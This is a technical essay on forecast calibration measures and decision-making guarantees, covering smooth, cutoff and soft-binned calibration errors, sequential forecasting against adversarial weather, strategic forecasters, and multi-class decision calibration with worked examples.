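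An example based on Bairaktari and colleagues' version of this proof shows why the square root is unavoidable. One forecaster says 40% on half the days and 60% on the other half, and it rains on 50% of the days in each half. Another always says 40%, and it rains on 39% of days. Both have a smooth error of 0.01. A user with a threshold of 45% should act on a 40% forecast from the first forecaster but not from the second. If the user doesn't know which forecaster they have, any rule they choose, even a random one, can lose about 0.03 a day with one of the two. Shrinking the example until the smooth error is 0.0001 reduces the loss to about 0.003, but the loss is then about 33 times the smooth error, up from 3 times.

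Smooth calibration error can therefore bound the payoff lost by every user who randomises, but the bound depends on the square root of the error, which is much harder to estimate. If 10,000 forecasts give a sampling error of about 0.01, its square root is 0.1. Halving that square root to 0.05 takes 16 times as many forecasts.

### Cutoff calibration

Raphael Rossellini and colleagues proposed the *cutoff calibration error* in 2025. For any range of forecasts, such as 20% to 35%, the probabilities add up to an expected number of events. The error for that range is the difference between the expected number and the number that happened, divided by the number of forecasts in the whole record. The cutoff calibration error is the largest error for any range. In effect, it applies Höltgen's adding-up test to every range.

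For the forecaster who says 50.01% and 49.99%, a range that contains only one of the two numbers gives a cutoff error of 0.25, so cutoff error detects a problem that smooth calibration misses. It is just as easy to estimate, with a sampling error proportional to 1/√T.

Its guarantee covers users who act on the exact forecasts, but it limits only what they could have gained by moving their thresholds. Suppose a user with a threshold of 25% had instead acted on every forecast above 15%. The change affects only days with forecasts between 15% and 25%. It would have raised their payoff only if more than 25% of those days had been wet, which would mean it rained more often than the forecasts implied. For a stake of 1, the gain can't exceed the cutoff error. Since stakes add up to at most 2, no user can gain more than twice the cutoff error by moving their thresholds.

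Moving thresholds is equivalent to correcting the forecasts with a *monotone* rule, one that never reverses the order of two forecasts. Subtracting ten points from every forecast is monotone, but undoing the printing error that swapped Ana's two numbers is not, because it reverses their order. A monotone rule could have led the umbrella carrier to carry the umbrella every day, but not to swap the two actions.

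Other errors can have almost no effect on the cutoff measure. Suppose a forecaster uses 600 different numbers equally often, from 20.1% to 80.0% in steps of 0.1, and they are alternately 10 points too low and 10 points too high. In any range, the errors cancel except for at most one number, so the cutoff error is only 0.1/600, or about 0.0002. A user in the number-naming task loses 0.01, about 60 times as much, and finer steps would make the ratio larger. No monotone rule would recover much of this loss.

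Users with few actions have some further protection. Aaron Roth and Mirah Shi showed that swap regret is at most a constant times the cutoff error times the number of actions. This bound is useful for the umbrella carrier, who has two actions, but weak for someone choosing among many possible prices or doses.

Users can also reduce the harm by acting differently. For example, if they grouped the 600 forecasts by whole percentages, the errors would cancel. But Bairaktari and colleagues prove that even users who can round or randomise may face losses that shrink only in proportion to the 2/3 power of the cutoff error. ChatGPT Pro found the proof, and the researchers checked it. The sampling error in a guarantee for all users then shrinks no faster than 1/∛T, where T is the number of forecasts, so halving it takes at least eight times as many forecasts.

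### Which corrections can we test for?

In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan and colleagues use other families of corrections to extend the idea of limiting regrets. They define the CDL *relative to a family* as the most any user could gain by applying a correction from that family to the forecasts. A larger family gives users a stronger guarantee but takes more data to test.

The amount of data needed depends on how many different patterns of decisions the family of corrections can produce. For a user with a threshold of 50% and a list of distinct forecasts, each correction determines which forecasts the user acts on. The *VC dimension* of these patterns is the length of the longest list for which the family can produce every possible pattern. It is 1 for monotone corrections, because no monotone correction can make the user act on the lower of two forecasts but not the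 higher. It is infinite for the family of all corrections, so no finite record is enough.

Their most surprising result is that it doesn't help to allow only gentle corrections, which never move two forecasts further apart. The same restriction on the weights did make the smooth error easy to estimate. But a gentle correction can move every forecast very close to the user's threshold, some just above it and some just below. The corrected forecasts hardly differ from one another, yet they can produce any pattern of decisions, so the VC dimension is again infinite.

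The largest family for which they find an efficient test lets a user act on up to r separate ranges of forecasts. With r = 1, this family includes every monotone correction and the swap that would undo Ana's printing error. Larger values of r allow more complicated errors but require longer records. The forecaster with 600 alternating errors would need an r of about 300 at the worst thresholds if those errors were large enough to cross them all.

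This approach also gives guarantees for methods people already use to correct forecasts. The *pool adjacent violators* algorithm sorts past cases by forecast and merges neighbouring groups until the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises. It then replaces each forecast with the observed frequency in its group. Gopalan and colleagues show that the result is about as good for every user as the best monotone correction that user could have chosen. Leaving the forecasts alone counts as a monotone correction, so with enough data this method can't do any user much harm. This guarantee is useful because Feng and colleagues found that common recalibration methods often made forecasts less useful for decisions.

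Bairaktari and colleagues object that choosing a family of corrections means assuming something about the forecaster's errors that users can't easily check. Someone who tests only monotone corrections will find forecasts that are consistently too high or too low, but may miss other errors. One could reply that a correction too complicated to learn from the record is useless, so users have no reason to regret not making it.

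### Rounding before acting

Bairaktari and colleagues prefer to let users regret any change of action, but ask them to round the forecasts first. Unlike the forecaster's errors, rounding is under the user's control.

An older measure already works this way. It is twice the ECE of the forecasts after each one is rounded down to one of m evenly spaced values. Since CDL is at most twice the ECE, this measure is an upper limit on the loss of everyone who acts on the rounded forecasts. Rounding adds an error of about 1/m, and sampling adds one of about √(m/T), because each bin contains only about T/m of the T forecasts. Choosing m close to ∛T balances the two errors. For a million forecasts, this means 100 bins and an error on the order of 0.01.

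Their own measure, the *soft-binned calibration decision loss* (SCDL), uses the data more efficiently. The calculation has four steps.

1. Round each forecast at random to one of the two nearest multiples of 1/m, with odds that keep its average unchanged. If m = 10, a forecast of 23% becomes 20% with probability 0.7 and 30% with probability 0.3.
2. Find the threshold at which users of the rounded forecasts lose most, ignoring errors small enough to come from the rounding itself.
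3. Repeat this for m = 2, 4, 8 and so on. For each m, take the larger of the loss and 1/m.
4. Report the smallest of these results.

The worse calibrated the forecasts are, the coarser the grid used to round them. A user who rounds the forecasts to this grid and then best-responds has a swap regret of at most four times the SCDL, whatever their payoffs. The SCDL is zero only for perfectly calibrated forecasts, and small changes in the forecasts change it only slightly.

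SCDL needs less data than binned ECE because sampling errors spread across many bins do little harm to any one user. Hu and Wu's analysis covers a case like this one. Suppose 10,000 forecasts fall equally into 100 bins, and chance puts the frequency in every bin 10 percentage points away from the forecast. The ECE is 0.1. But a user is affected only by the 20 or so bins within 10 points of their threshold, and by about 5 points on average, so the CDL is no more than about 0.02.

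| Measure | Users covered | Sampling error in T forecasts | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDL | All who act on the exact forecast | Does not shrink | No amount is enough |
| Square root of smooth error | All who randomise suitably | T^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| Cutoff error | Those who would only move their thresholds | T^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Binned ECE | All who round | T^(−1/3) | 8 times |
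| SCDL | All who round | T^(−1/2), times a logarithmic factor | Slightly over 4 times |

No measure that covers all users can do much better than SCDL. Suppose the chance of rain is 50% every day and a forecaster says so. Over T days, the share of wet days will typically differ from one half by about 1/√T. Someone who predicts rain or no rain each day will therefore lose about that much compared with always making whichever call turned out better, however they use the forecasts. Users who act on the exact forecasts still have no testable guarantee against every regret.

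The guarantee is also loose. In one of Bairaktari and colleagues' simulations, the SCDL averaged 0.036, so users who round can be sure of losing no more than 0.144 on the 0-to-1 scale. For the umbrella carrier, that limit is 0.43 a day, which is more than the 0.30 a day she gains by using Ana's forecasts instead of the almanac's. Her actual loss may be far smaller, but she couldn't tell from the guarantee alone that the forecasts were worth following.

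The same simulations compared how well the measures tracked the loss of a user who had a threshold of 35% and didn't round. For ordinary forecasts, every measure except smooth calibration did well. When the researchers reversed the forecasts, so that 30% became 70%, the cutoff error no longer tracked the user's loss. SCDL tracked it moderately well, and ECE with ten bins still tracked it closely. SCDL estimates varied least in three of the four settings, but in the fourth they varied about twice as much as estimates of the cutoff error. An evaluator who knows the user's threshold and has enough data can estimate that user's loss directly instead of choosing among these measures.

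## Forecasting in sequence for users with unknown payoffs

CDL and the other measures apply to a finished record. A forecaster has to choose each day's forecast before knowing the outcome, and usually without knowing who will act on the forecast. Gopalan and Hu point out that calibration would be easy if the forecaster had the whole record in advance, because they could forecast the overall frequency of rain every day. But the forecaster doesn't know that frequency on the first day.

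Researchers study the problem as a game. Each day the forecaster announces a probability of rain, and then it rains or stays dry. Researchers imagine an opponent who controls the weather, knows the forecaster's method and wants the forecasts to fail, so that any guarantees they prove hold for every pattern of weather. The opponent has seen every past forecast but must choose today's weather before seeing today's forecast.

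### Calibration against any weather

If the forecasting method involves no chance, the opponent can work out each forecast in advance and choose the weather that defeated Oakes's forecasters, dry after forecasts above 50% and wet otherwise. Hu and Wu note that the ECE is then at least 1/2 however long the game lasts. In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can drive the ECE towards zero against any opponent.

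Foster published a simpler method in 1999, and a version of it shows why randomness helps. Divide the scale from 0% to 100% into m equal intervals and forecast only their midpoints. With ten intervals, the forecasts are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on. Keep a record of how often it has rained after each one. A forecast is "too low" if rain has followed it more often than the top of its interval, "too high" if less often than the bottom, and "fine" otherwise or if it is still unused. Then, each morning:

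1. If some forecast is fine, announce it.
2. If none is, find a forecast that is too low whose upper neighbour is too high, and pick one of the two at random.

Such a pair always exists in the second case. The 5% forecast can't be too high, because it can't rain on less than 0% of days, and the 95% forecast can't be too low. So somewhere between them, a forecast that is too low must be next to one that is too high.

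Suppose the pair is 35% and 45%, whose intervals meet at 40%. After the 35% forecasts there have been two more wet days than a 40% frequency would give, and after the 45% forecasts there has been one fewer. The method picks 35% with probability 1/3 and 45% with probability 2/3, so the forecast with the larger error gets the smaller chance. If it rains, a 35% forecast increases its error by 0.6, which raises the square of that error by about 2 × 2 × 0.6 = 2.4. A 45% forecast reduces its error by 0.6, which lowers the square by about 2 × 1 × 0.6 = 1.2. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel. On a dry day the errors change by 0.4 in the opposite directions, and the effects on the squares cancel again. The opponent doesn't know which forecast the method will pick, so neither rain nor dry weather makes the errors worse on average.

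The calculation leaves out a small remainder, the square of the day's change, which is at most 1. After T days the squared errors therefore add up to at most T on average, and by a standard inequality the m errors themselves add up to at most √(mT). Using midpoints adds at most T/(2m). Over a million days with 100 intervals, the total is at most 10,000 + 5,000 = 15,000, which gives an ECE of at most 0.015. The best choice of m grows like ∛T, and the total error then grows like T^(2/3).

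Sergiu Hart found another proof, which Dai and Fishelson (2026) outline in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*. Suppose the opponent had to reveal the chance of rain each morning. The forecaster could announce that chance, rounded to the nearest point on a grid, and be nearly calibrated. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that if the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy the opponent might reveal, some randomised strategy does equally well without the revelation. This proves that a good forecaster exists but doesn't provide a practical way to compute the forecasts.

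Both arguments hold only if the opponent acts before seeing the forecast. That is a safe assumption for rain, but less so for a share price or an election, where people may read the forecast and respond to it.

The forecaster doesn't need randomness if errors at neighbouring forecasts are allowed to cancel. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) cites a deterministic method whose forecasts differ from perfectly calibrated ones by a total of at most 2√T + 1 over T days. Over a million days, that averages at most about 0.2 percentage points a day. But users who act on the exact numbers can still lose a lot, as they did with forecasts of 49.99% and 50.01%.

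### Calibration without expertise

Foster's method would produce calibrated forecasts of rain, loan defaults or tumours by the same procedure, because nothing in it depends on clouds, pressure or seasons. A good calibration record is therefore no evidence that a forecaster knows the subject. Dawid proved that coherent forecasters expect to be calibrated, but a forecaster using Foster's method is calibrated without having any beliefs about the weather.

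If it rains at random on 30% of days, the method settles on forecasts near 30%, like the almanac. The umbrella carrier then does no better than if they carried the umbrella every day. The method still has some value to a newcomer who doesn't know the base rate, because it leads them to the best fixed action.

Foster and Hart (2025), in *Proper Calibeating*, treat expertise as a forecaster's way of sorting days into groups. They also show how to combine one person's expertise with calibration from the past record. Their method, which they call "calibeating", replaces each number the expert announces with the frequency of rain on past days when the expert announced the same number. Ana's colleague says 20% on days when it rains half the time, so the replacement would soon be close to 50%, and the umbrella carrier would avoid nearly all the loss from trusting the colleague. In the long run,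 whatever the weather, the new forecasts have a Brier score at least as good as the expert's would have been after recalibration.

### Low regret for every user

The Brier guarantee doesn't cover every user. If an expert always gives the same forecast, the replacement is the frequency of rain so far. Foster and Hart consider weather that alternates between dry and wet days, starting with a dry one. After an even number of days the frequency is exactly 50%, and the next day is dry. After an odd number it is below 50%, and the next day is wet. A yes/no caller who says "yes" at 50% or above is therefore wrong every day, while one who gave the same answer every day would be right half the time.

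Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, prove that for any bounded proper score, some forecasts do about as well on it as a constant forecast of the base rate, yet leave some user worse off by a fixed amount per day. They therefore consider all users at once, defining the *U-calibration error* as the largest external regret of any user whose payoffs lie between −1 and 1. If this error grows more slowly than T, no such user would have earned noticeably more per day from the best fixed action than from following the forecasts.

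Calibration is enough to ensure this. Kleinberg and colleagues show that no user's total regret exceeds four times the total calibration error. But calibration isn't necessary, because external regret doesn't count some of the harm miscalibration does. Hu and Wu give the example of a forecaster who gives a 25% chance of rain on days that stay dry and 75% on days when it rains. Like forecaster A's, these forecasts lie between the base rate and the true frequencies, so the U-calibration error is zero, although the ECE is 0.25.

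The walker who chooses between no gear, a raincoat, and a raincoat with an umbrella can still regret trusting this forecaster. The table shows the walker's losses over four days.

| | Day 1: 25%, dry | Day 2: 75%, wet | Day 3: 25%, dry | Day 4: 75%, wet | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecasts | 1 (raincoat) | 0 (both) | 1 (raincoat) | 0 (both) | 2 |
| Always take the raincoat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
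| Always take both | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Always go without | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Replace "raincoat" with "no gear" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The walker's external regret is negative, because every fixed action would have lost at least 2 more than the walker did, but the swap regret is 2. A user with only two actions would have no swap regret here, because they would either act correctly every day or take the best fixed action every day.

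External regret therefore shows whether users would have done better to ignore the forecasts, and swap regret shows whether they would have done better to read them differently. Low external regret is enough for a newcomer deciding whether to follow a weather service, but someone who has followed it for years and could learn the patterns in its errors has reason to want the stronger guarantee of low swap regret.

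In the latest version of their paper, from June 2026, Foster and Hart show that ordinary calibrated methods already give the stronger guarantee. They call a method *proper-calibrated* if the loss from miscalibration shrinks to zero under every bounded proper score at the same time. With suitable scaling, this loss is at most the square root of the loss under the Brier score. If the Brier loss from miscalibration is 0.0001, no user whose payoffs fit the scaling loses more than 0.01 a day. They also prove that a method is proper-calibrated exactly when every user with bounded payoffs has no regret in the long run, even compared with choosing a separate action for each forecast.

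### How fast the errors can shrink

Under these guarantees, the errors eventually vanish. The table gives the best rates known as of late 2026 against the worst possible weather. Each entry is a total over T days, omitting constant factors, so dividing by T gives the daily average.

| Error | Best known method | No method can beat |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | T^0.66294 | T^0.54389 |
| CDL | √T × log T | √T |
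| U-calibration error | √T | √T |
| Smooth calibration error | √T | √T |

For ECE, Foster and Vohra's rate of T^(2/3) remained the best known for more than two decades. Dagan and colleagues improved it in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024), but did not specify by how much. Their proof used the minimax theorem, and Zhang later gave an efficient algorithm in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026). In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, shown in the table. The practical gain is small, lowering the bound by about 5% over a million days if the constants are the same.

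The improvement comes from repairing old errors. Suppose rain has followed the 35% forecast too often. On a day when the chance of rain is slightly below 35%, forecasting 35% anyway brings that record closer to balance. Dagan and colleagues modeled how much a forecaster can repair as a board game. One player points to an empty cell in a row. The other marks it with a plus or a minus, and may erase any minuses to its left and any pluses to its right. A plus stands for a forecast that rain has followed too often, and erasing a mark stands for a repair. The fewer marks the second player can leave on the board, the lower the calibration error.

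CDL can shrink faster because ECE counts the chance error at every forecast value, while a user loses only from errors that cross their threshold. A value that the forecaster uses on n days will typically be off by about 1/√n by chance, which adds about √n to the total calibration error. Suppose all forecasts are multiples of 1/m, and consider the value k steps from the threshold. Its error can reach the threshold only if 1/√n is at least about k/m, which means that √n is at most about m/k. The user can therefore lose at most about m/k in total from this value. Adding up m/1 + m/2 + m/3 and so on gives about m × log m. If m is √T, the total is about √T × log T, and rounding to this grid adds only about √T. Hu and Wu used this gap between the two measures to design an efficient algorithm.

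The logarithm matters for records of realistic length. Ignoring constants, (log T)/√T falls below the 1/∛T of Foster and Vohra's method only after more than 20 million forecasts. No doctor will ever make that many, though a national service that forecasts for thousands of towns could do so in a few years.

U-calibration avoids the logarithm. The method of Kleinberg and colleagues draws each forecast at random from around the past frequency of rain, in such a way that each user acts as if they were running a standard learning algorithm on their own payoffs. But this randomness makes the forecasts worse for users who need precise numbers. In a desert where it never rains, the method has at least a 12% chance of forecasting rain with certainty on each of roughly the first √T days. Over a million days, this adds at least 119 to the total Brier score, which would otherwise be zero. *Toward Simultaneously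 Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) removes most of this added error by using noise whose size on day t is about 1/√t. The squares of the noise add up to only about log T, or 14 for a million days, ignoring constants. A single forecaster can therefore keep regret near √T for every user with bounded payoffs, and near log T for those whose payoffs vary smoothly with the forecast, as in the number-naming task.

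A similar result holds for swap regret, the stronger kind of regret. *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration* (2025) gives one algorithm whose total swap regret is about T^(1/3) for some classes of scores, including the log score. For other users it guarantees only about T^(2/3), which is worse than the guarantee from Hu and Wu's method.

The figure for smooth calibration was the last in the table to be settled. When a fair coin decides the weather each day, luck alone produces an error of about √T, but the forecaster can keep the smooth error tiny by shading later forecasts slightly to cancel past errors. Ji and Gu designed an opponent who chooses the weather to make this strategy fail. When it has rained more than the forecasts implied, the opponent raises the chance of rain, so a forecaster who wants to cancel the excess must push already high forecasts higher still.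 The high forecasts then turn out too high and the low ones too low, which adds to the smooth error. If the accumulated excess reaches √T/3, the opponent makes it rain every day from then on, so the excess can never shrink. After a shortfall of the same size, the opponent keeps every remaining day dry. Whatever the forecaster does, the smooth error is at least 0.058√T on average. GPT-6 Astra helped to develop the proof.

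### Forecasters who play to the score

So far the forecaster has been trying to help, but a forecaster who knows the weather and wants a good calibration score may do better by misreporting. Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1985 that scoring calibration over a limited period encourages forecasters to hedge.

Suppose an employer will judge a forecaster's calibration over ten days. She has said 30% on nine of them, and it rained on two. Those forecasts implied 2.7 wet days, 0.7 more than occurred. On the last day she is 90% sure of rain. If she says 90%, the gap of 0.7 for her 30% forecasts remains, and the new forecast adds an expected gap of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, for a total of 0.88. If she says 30% instead, her ten forecasts will imply three wet days. Rain would make her perfectly calibrated, and a dry day would leave a gap of 1, so the expected total is 0.10.

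This lie could hurt the concert promoter, who cancels above 60%. The promoter would go ahead with the show, for an expected payoff of −1.8 instead of −0.3. A proper score would have discouraged the lie, which raises the forecaster's expected Brier penalty for the day from 0.09 to 0.45.

Measures built on users' regret have the same weakness. Qiao and Zhao (2025) show in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* that U-calibration rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster knows that the chance of rain is 20% on 500 days and 80% on another 500. By luck, it rains on 110 of the 20% days instead of 100. If the forecaster is honest, a user with a threshold just above 20% does nothing on those days but would have done better by acting. This user's regret is about 10 for a stake of 1. If the forecaster says 40% and 60% instead, the same user acts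 every day, which is the best fixed action, and no user has any regret. But a user with a threshold of 30% loses 40 by acting on the drier days. External regret doesn't count that loss, because acting every day is the best fixed action for this user too.

Qiao and Zhao propose a measure with much less of this problem. They start with the *step calibration error*, which works like the cutoff calibration error but covers only ranges of forecasts that start at 0% and gives the largest gap as a number of wet days. This error limits every user's external regret. A fair coin then decides whether each day counts, and the final score is the average step error over all possible results of the tosses. A forecaster can no longer rely on cancelling an old error with a new one, because one of the two days may not count.

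For the forecaster on her tenth day, the expected errors are as follows.

| | Says 90% (honest) | Says 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Total calibration error | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Step calibration error | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Step calibration error with the lottery | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Lying still helps a little, but it no longer cuts the error to an eighth. Qiao and Zhao prove that if each day's chance of rain is independent of earlier weather, an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant times the lowest that any strategy could achieve. Honesty is exactly optimal under a proper score such as the Brier score, but a good Brier score doesn't protect every user.

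When the chances do depend on earlier weather, the guarantee needs a further assumption. For example, suppose the chance of rain starts at 50%. After each wet day, all later chances are slightly higher than that day's, and after each dry day they are slightly lower, so the sequence might begin 50% (wet), 50.05% (dry), 50.025%. The chances converge to a limit. Every wet day had a forecast below that limit and every dry day had one above it, so a user whose threshold is exactly at the limit makes the wrong choice every day, even though every forecast gave the true chance. A forecaster who said 50% throughout would have left all users with little regret. Qiao and Zhao prove that any measure that limits users' regret and gives a low error to someone who says 50% about fair coins must penalise honest forecasts heavily in some situations.

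They avoid this problem by assuming that some randomness blurs each day's true chance, so nobody can arrange the chances this finely. If the blur has width c, forecasting honestly raises the measured error by at most a factor that grows like √log(1/c), plus a smaller term. Again ignoring constants, this factor is about 2.6 for a blur of a tenth of a percentage point and 3.7 for one a thousand times finer. The assumption seems mild for weather. They also assume that the forecaster knows the true chances, which real forecasters don't.

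### Forecasters who want to steer the user

Some forecasters care less about their score than about what users do. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) study a forecaster who can issue any forecasts whose ECE stays within a limit, and a user who takes those forecasts at face value.

Suppose a taxi company publishes Ana's forecasts, and customers take a taxi when the forecast is 40% or more. It rains half the time on 50 of the 100 days and 10% of the time on the others. If the forecasts were honest, customers would take taxis on 50 days. The company can sell rides on more days without any miscalibration by forecasting 40% on all the wetter days and on 16 or 17 of the drier ones, since it rains on 40% of those days overall. If the company is allowed an ECE of 0.04, it can forecast 40% on 30 of the drier days instead. It then rains on 28 of the 80 days with a 40% forecast, four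 fewer than the 32 the forecasts imply.

| Forecasts | Days with a taxi | Customer's gain over never taking one (stake of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50 | 5 |
| Mixed but calibrated | about 67 | 0 |
| Mixed, with an ECE of 0.04 | 80 | −4 |

The limit on ECE keeps the customer's loss from outright exaggeration to at most 4. Even without exaggeration, the customer loses 5 because the company has hidden the difference between wetter and drier days, and no calibration test would detect this.

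Feng and Tang find that when the forecaster's payoff depends only on the number announced and the user's response to it, the best strategy is to shade high forecasts upwards and low ones downwards, and to stay calibrated in the middle. A point of shading uses up the same amount of the ECE allowance anywhere on the scale, so the forecaster shades at the ends, where each point gains the most. The taxi company gains nothing from lower forecasts, so it exaggerates only upwards. Feng and Tang note that neural networks' extreme forecasts are often too extreme in the same way, and suggest that their result explains this if the network's training objective is treated as the forecaster's payoff. The analogy is loose, because the training objective isn't a payoff from anyone's response to the forecasts.

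They also give an efficient algorithm that finds the best shading for any payoffs and any allowance. The customer's main defence is to stop taking the numbers at face value. A customer who kept a record of the exaggerated forecasts would find that it rained after only 35% of the "40%" ones, and would walk, but a record of the calibrated forecasts would show nothing wrong.

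## Forecasts over many possible outcomes

A program that reads photographs of skin lesions may give a probability to each of seven conditions instead of just one. Its forecast is a list of probabilities that add up to 1. A user can still find a best response by weighting the payoff in each outcome by that outcome's probability.

The theorem that users should take calibrated forecasts at face value also carries over to many outcomes, but only if the forecasts are *fully calibrated*. Forecasts are fully calibrated if, among the cases given the same list of probabilities, each outcome happens with the frequency listed for it. Checking this requires grouping the cases by the whole list. If forecasters use whole percentages, there are 101 possible lists for two outcomes, 5,151 for three and about 1.7 billion for seven. No hospital sees enough patients for most of the seven-outcome lists to come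 up even once.

Coarser forecasts don't help much. A forecaster who only marks each outcome as "likely" or "unlikely" still has almost 2^C possible forecasts for C outcomes, which is about 10^301 for the 1,000 categories of a standard image-recognition test. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum proved in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) that even distinguishing a fully calibrated forecaster from one that is far from calibrated can take a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Smooth calibration error is easy to estimate for two outcomes, but the number of cases needed can also grow exponentially as outcomes are added.

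### Checking only the top-ranked outcome

The usual shortcut is to check only the outcome with the highest probability. A forecaster has *top-outcome* or *confidence* calibration if the top-ranked outcome happens 60% of the time when its forecast probability is 60%, and likewise for every other probability.

| Diagnosis | Forecast | Patients who have it |
|---|---|---|
| Mole | 60% | 60 |
| Wart | 35% | 10 |
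| Melanoma | 5% | 30 |

The program passes because it gives "mole" the highest probability, 60%, and 60 patients have moles. Suppose a doctor loses 1 by removing a harmless lesion and 9 by leaving a melanoma. According to the forecast, the expected loss is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 for leaving a lesion and 0.95 for removing it, so the doctor leaves all 100. The total loss is 270, whereas removing them all would have lost 70.

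The test does give some users exactly the protection they need, as Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) showed in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*. These users either name an outcome or say "I don't know", and they lose 1 for a wrong answer and a smaller fixed amount for abstaining. The doctor faces a different kind of decision.

Another shortcut, *class-wise* calibration, checks the probability of each outcome separately. It would detect the melanoma error, but it can miss errors that matter to a user who cares about a combination of outcomes. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum give the example of someone who wants to know whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. The numbers below illustrate such an error. Each row is a forecast that the program gives to a third of the pictures, with the actual frequencies in brackets.

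| Cat | Dog | Car | Boat | Cat or dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (10%) | 20% (10%) | 30% (40%) | 30% (40%) | 40% (20%) |
| 20% (30%) | 40% (40%) | 30% (20%) | 10% (10%) | 60% (70%) |
| 40% (40%) | 20% (30%) | 10% (10%) | 30% (20%) | 60% (70%) |

The program's forecasts are calibrated for each of the four categories. For example, when it assigns a 20% probability to "cat", the picture shows a cat 10% of the time in one row and 30% in another, which averages 20%. But when it assigns cats and dogs a combined probability of 40%, only 20% of the pictures show either. A user who acts when the probability of an animal reaches 30% would therefore act on those pictures when they shouldn't.

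### Decision calibration

Zhao and colleagues start from the users' decisions instead. They fix a family of users, each with their own losses, and consider the decision rules that are best responses for someone in the family. Forecasts are *decision calibrated* for the family if every user can correctly work out the average loss of every such rule from the forecasts alone. In symbols, let pₖ be the probability of outcome k, a(p) the action that the rule assigns to forecast p, and ℓ(a, k) the loss from action a when k happens. Then the condition is

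mean of Σₖ pₖ · ℓ(a(p), k) = mean of ℓ(a(p), y),

where y is the outcome that actually happens. The left side needs no outcomes, so a hospital can calculate it before treating anyone. In the melanoma example it is 0.45 for the rule the doctor follows, while the right side is 2.7.

Two guarantees follow, like the "no surprises" and "no regrets" of full calibration. Users know their average loss in advance, which matters to a hospital that may never learn what happened to some of its patients. They also have no reason to regret passing over another rule in the family. By definition, a user's best response has the lowest predicted loss of all rules. Since the predicted losses are correct, it also has the lowest actual loss of any rule in the family.

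The strength of these guarantees depends on the family of users. Decision calibration is the same as top-outcome calibration if the family contains only people who name an outcome or abstain, and the same as full calibration if it contains everyone. Zhao and colleagues chose a family in between, which consists of all users with at most K actions (the doctor has two).

### Why a limited number of actions helps

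A user choosing among K actions divides the possible forecasts into K regions, one for each action. Expected loss is a weighted sum of the probabilities, so the boundaries between regions are flat. For any one division, the gap between predicted and actual loss depends only on the average error in each region, meaning the average forecast minus the actual frequencies. A region can contain thousands of patients even if no two have the same forecast.

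The forecaster doesn't know the users' losses, so they have to check every possible division. But flat boundaries can separate a given set of forecasts in only a limited number of ways, so once the record is reasonably long, a division is unlikely to look bad by chance. Zhao and colleagues proved that the number of cases required grows only polynomially with the number of actions, the number of outcomes and 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error.

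For any one user, this is nearly as good as full calibration. If we replaced every forecast in a region with the average forecast there, at most K different forecasts would remain, and they would be fully calibrated. The user would act as before, because the average of the forecasts in a region with flat boundaries of this kind lies in the same region. Full calibration is so hard to achieve because it requires keeping every forecast separate to serve users with an enormous number of actions.

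The same reasoning leads to a method for correcting forecasts.

1. Search for the division into K regions, with flat boundaries, on which the forecasts have the largest total error.
2. If that error is below ε, stop.
3. Otherwise, calculate the average of outcome minus forecast in each region, separately for each outcome.
4. Add these averages to every forecast in the region, adjusting the result if a probability falls outside the range from 0 to 1. Then go back to step 1.

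In the melanoma example, all the forecasts are in the doctor's "leave" region. The correction there is 0 for moles, −25 points for warts and +25 points for melanoma. The corrected forecast is 60% mole, 10% wart and 30% melanoma, so the doctor now removes the lesions. Each round reduces the mean squared error of the forecasts, so the method can't make them calibrated by making them vague, the way the almanac does. Because the error can't fall below zero, the method stops after at most a constant multiple of K/ε² rounds.

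Step 1 is the weak point because its search isn't guaranteed to find the worst division. An exact search over all divisions takes too long, so Zhao and colleagues blurred the boundaries and searched by gradient descent, the method of gradual adjustment used to train neural networks.

### The 2021 experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on HAM10000, a dataset of skin lesion images in seven categories. They trained a neural network that classified about 90% of the images correctly, and set aside about 15% of the data for correcting its forecasts and 10% for the final test. They then simulated 500 users, each with three possible actions, drawing every loss at random from a normal distribution, and measured the difference between each user's predicted and actual loss.

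The correction took about five rounds. It reduced both the average gap and the worst gap among the 500 users more than Dirichlet calibration, a correction method from 2019, did. The users' actual losses fell only slightly. The network's accuracy rose by 0.40 percentage points, and its squared error fell by 0.010. In a separate example, a hospital had to decide whether to treat patients. Its actual loss was generally much greater than the forecasts implied before the correction, but the two almost matched afterwards.

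They also tested networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large image collection. They used 40,000 images for the correction and 10,000 for the test. As they raised the number of categories from 10 to 1,000, the method helped less, needed more rounds, and became more likely to fit noise in the data. It still helped at 1,000 categories, where Dirichlet calibration left a gap too large to fit on their graph. Accuracy rose by 0.30 points.

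So users mainly gained a better idea of what to expect, and their results did not improve much. Random losses also just roughly approximate real ones. A real doctor's losses follow a pattern, such as being high for every untreated cancer, so forecasts could work well for typical users with random losses but fail that doctor.

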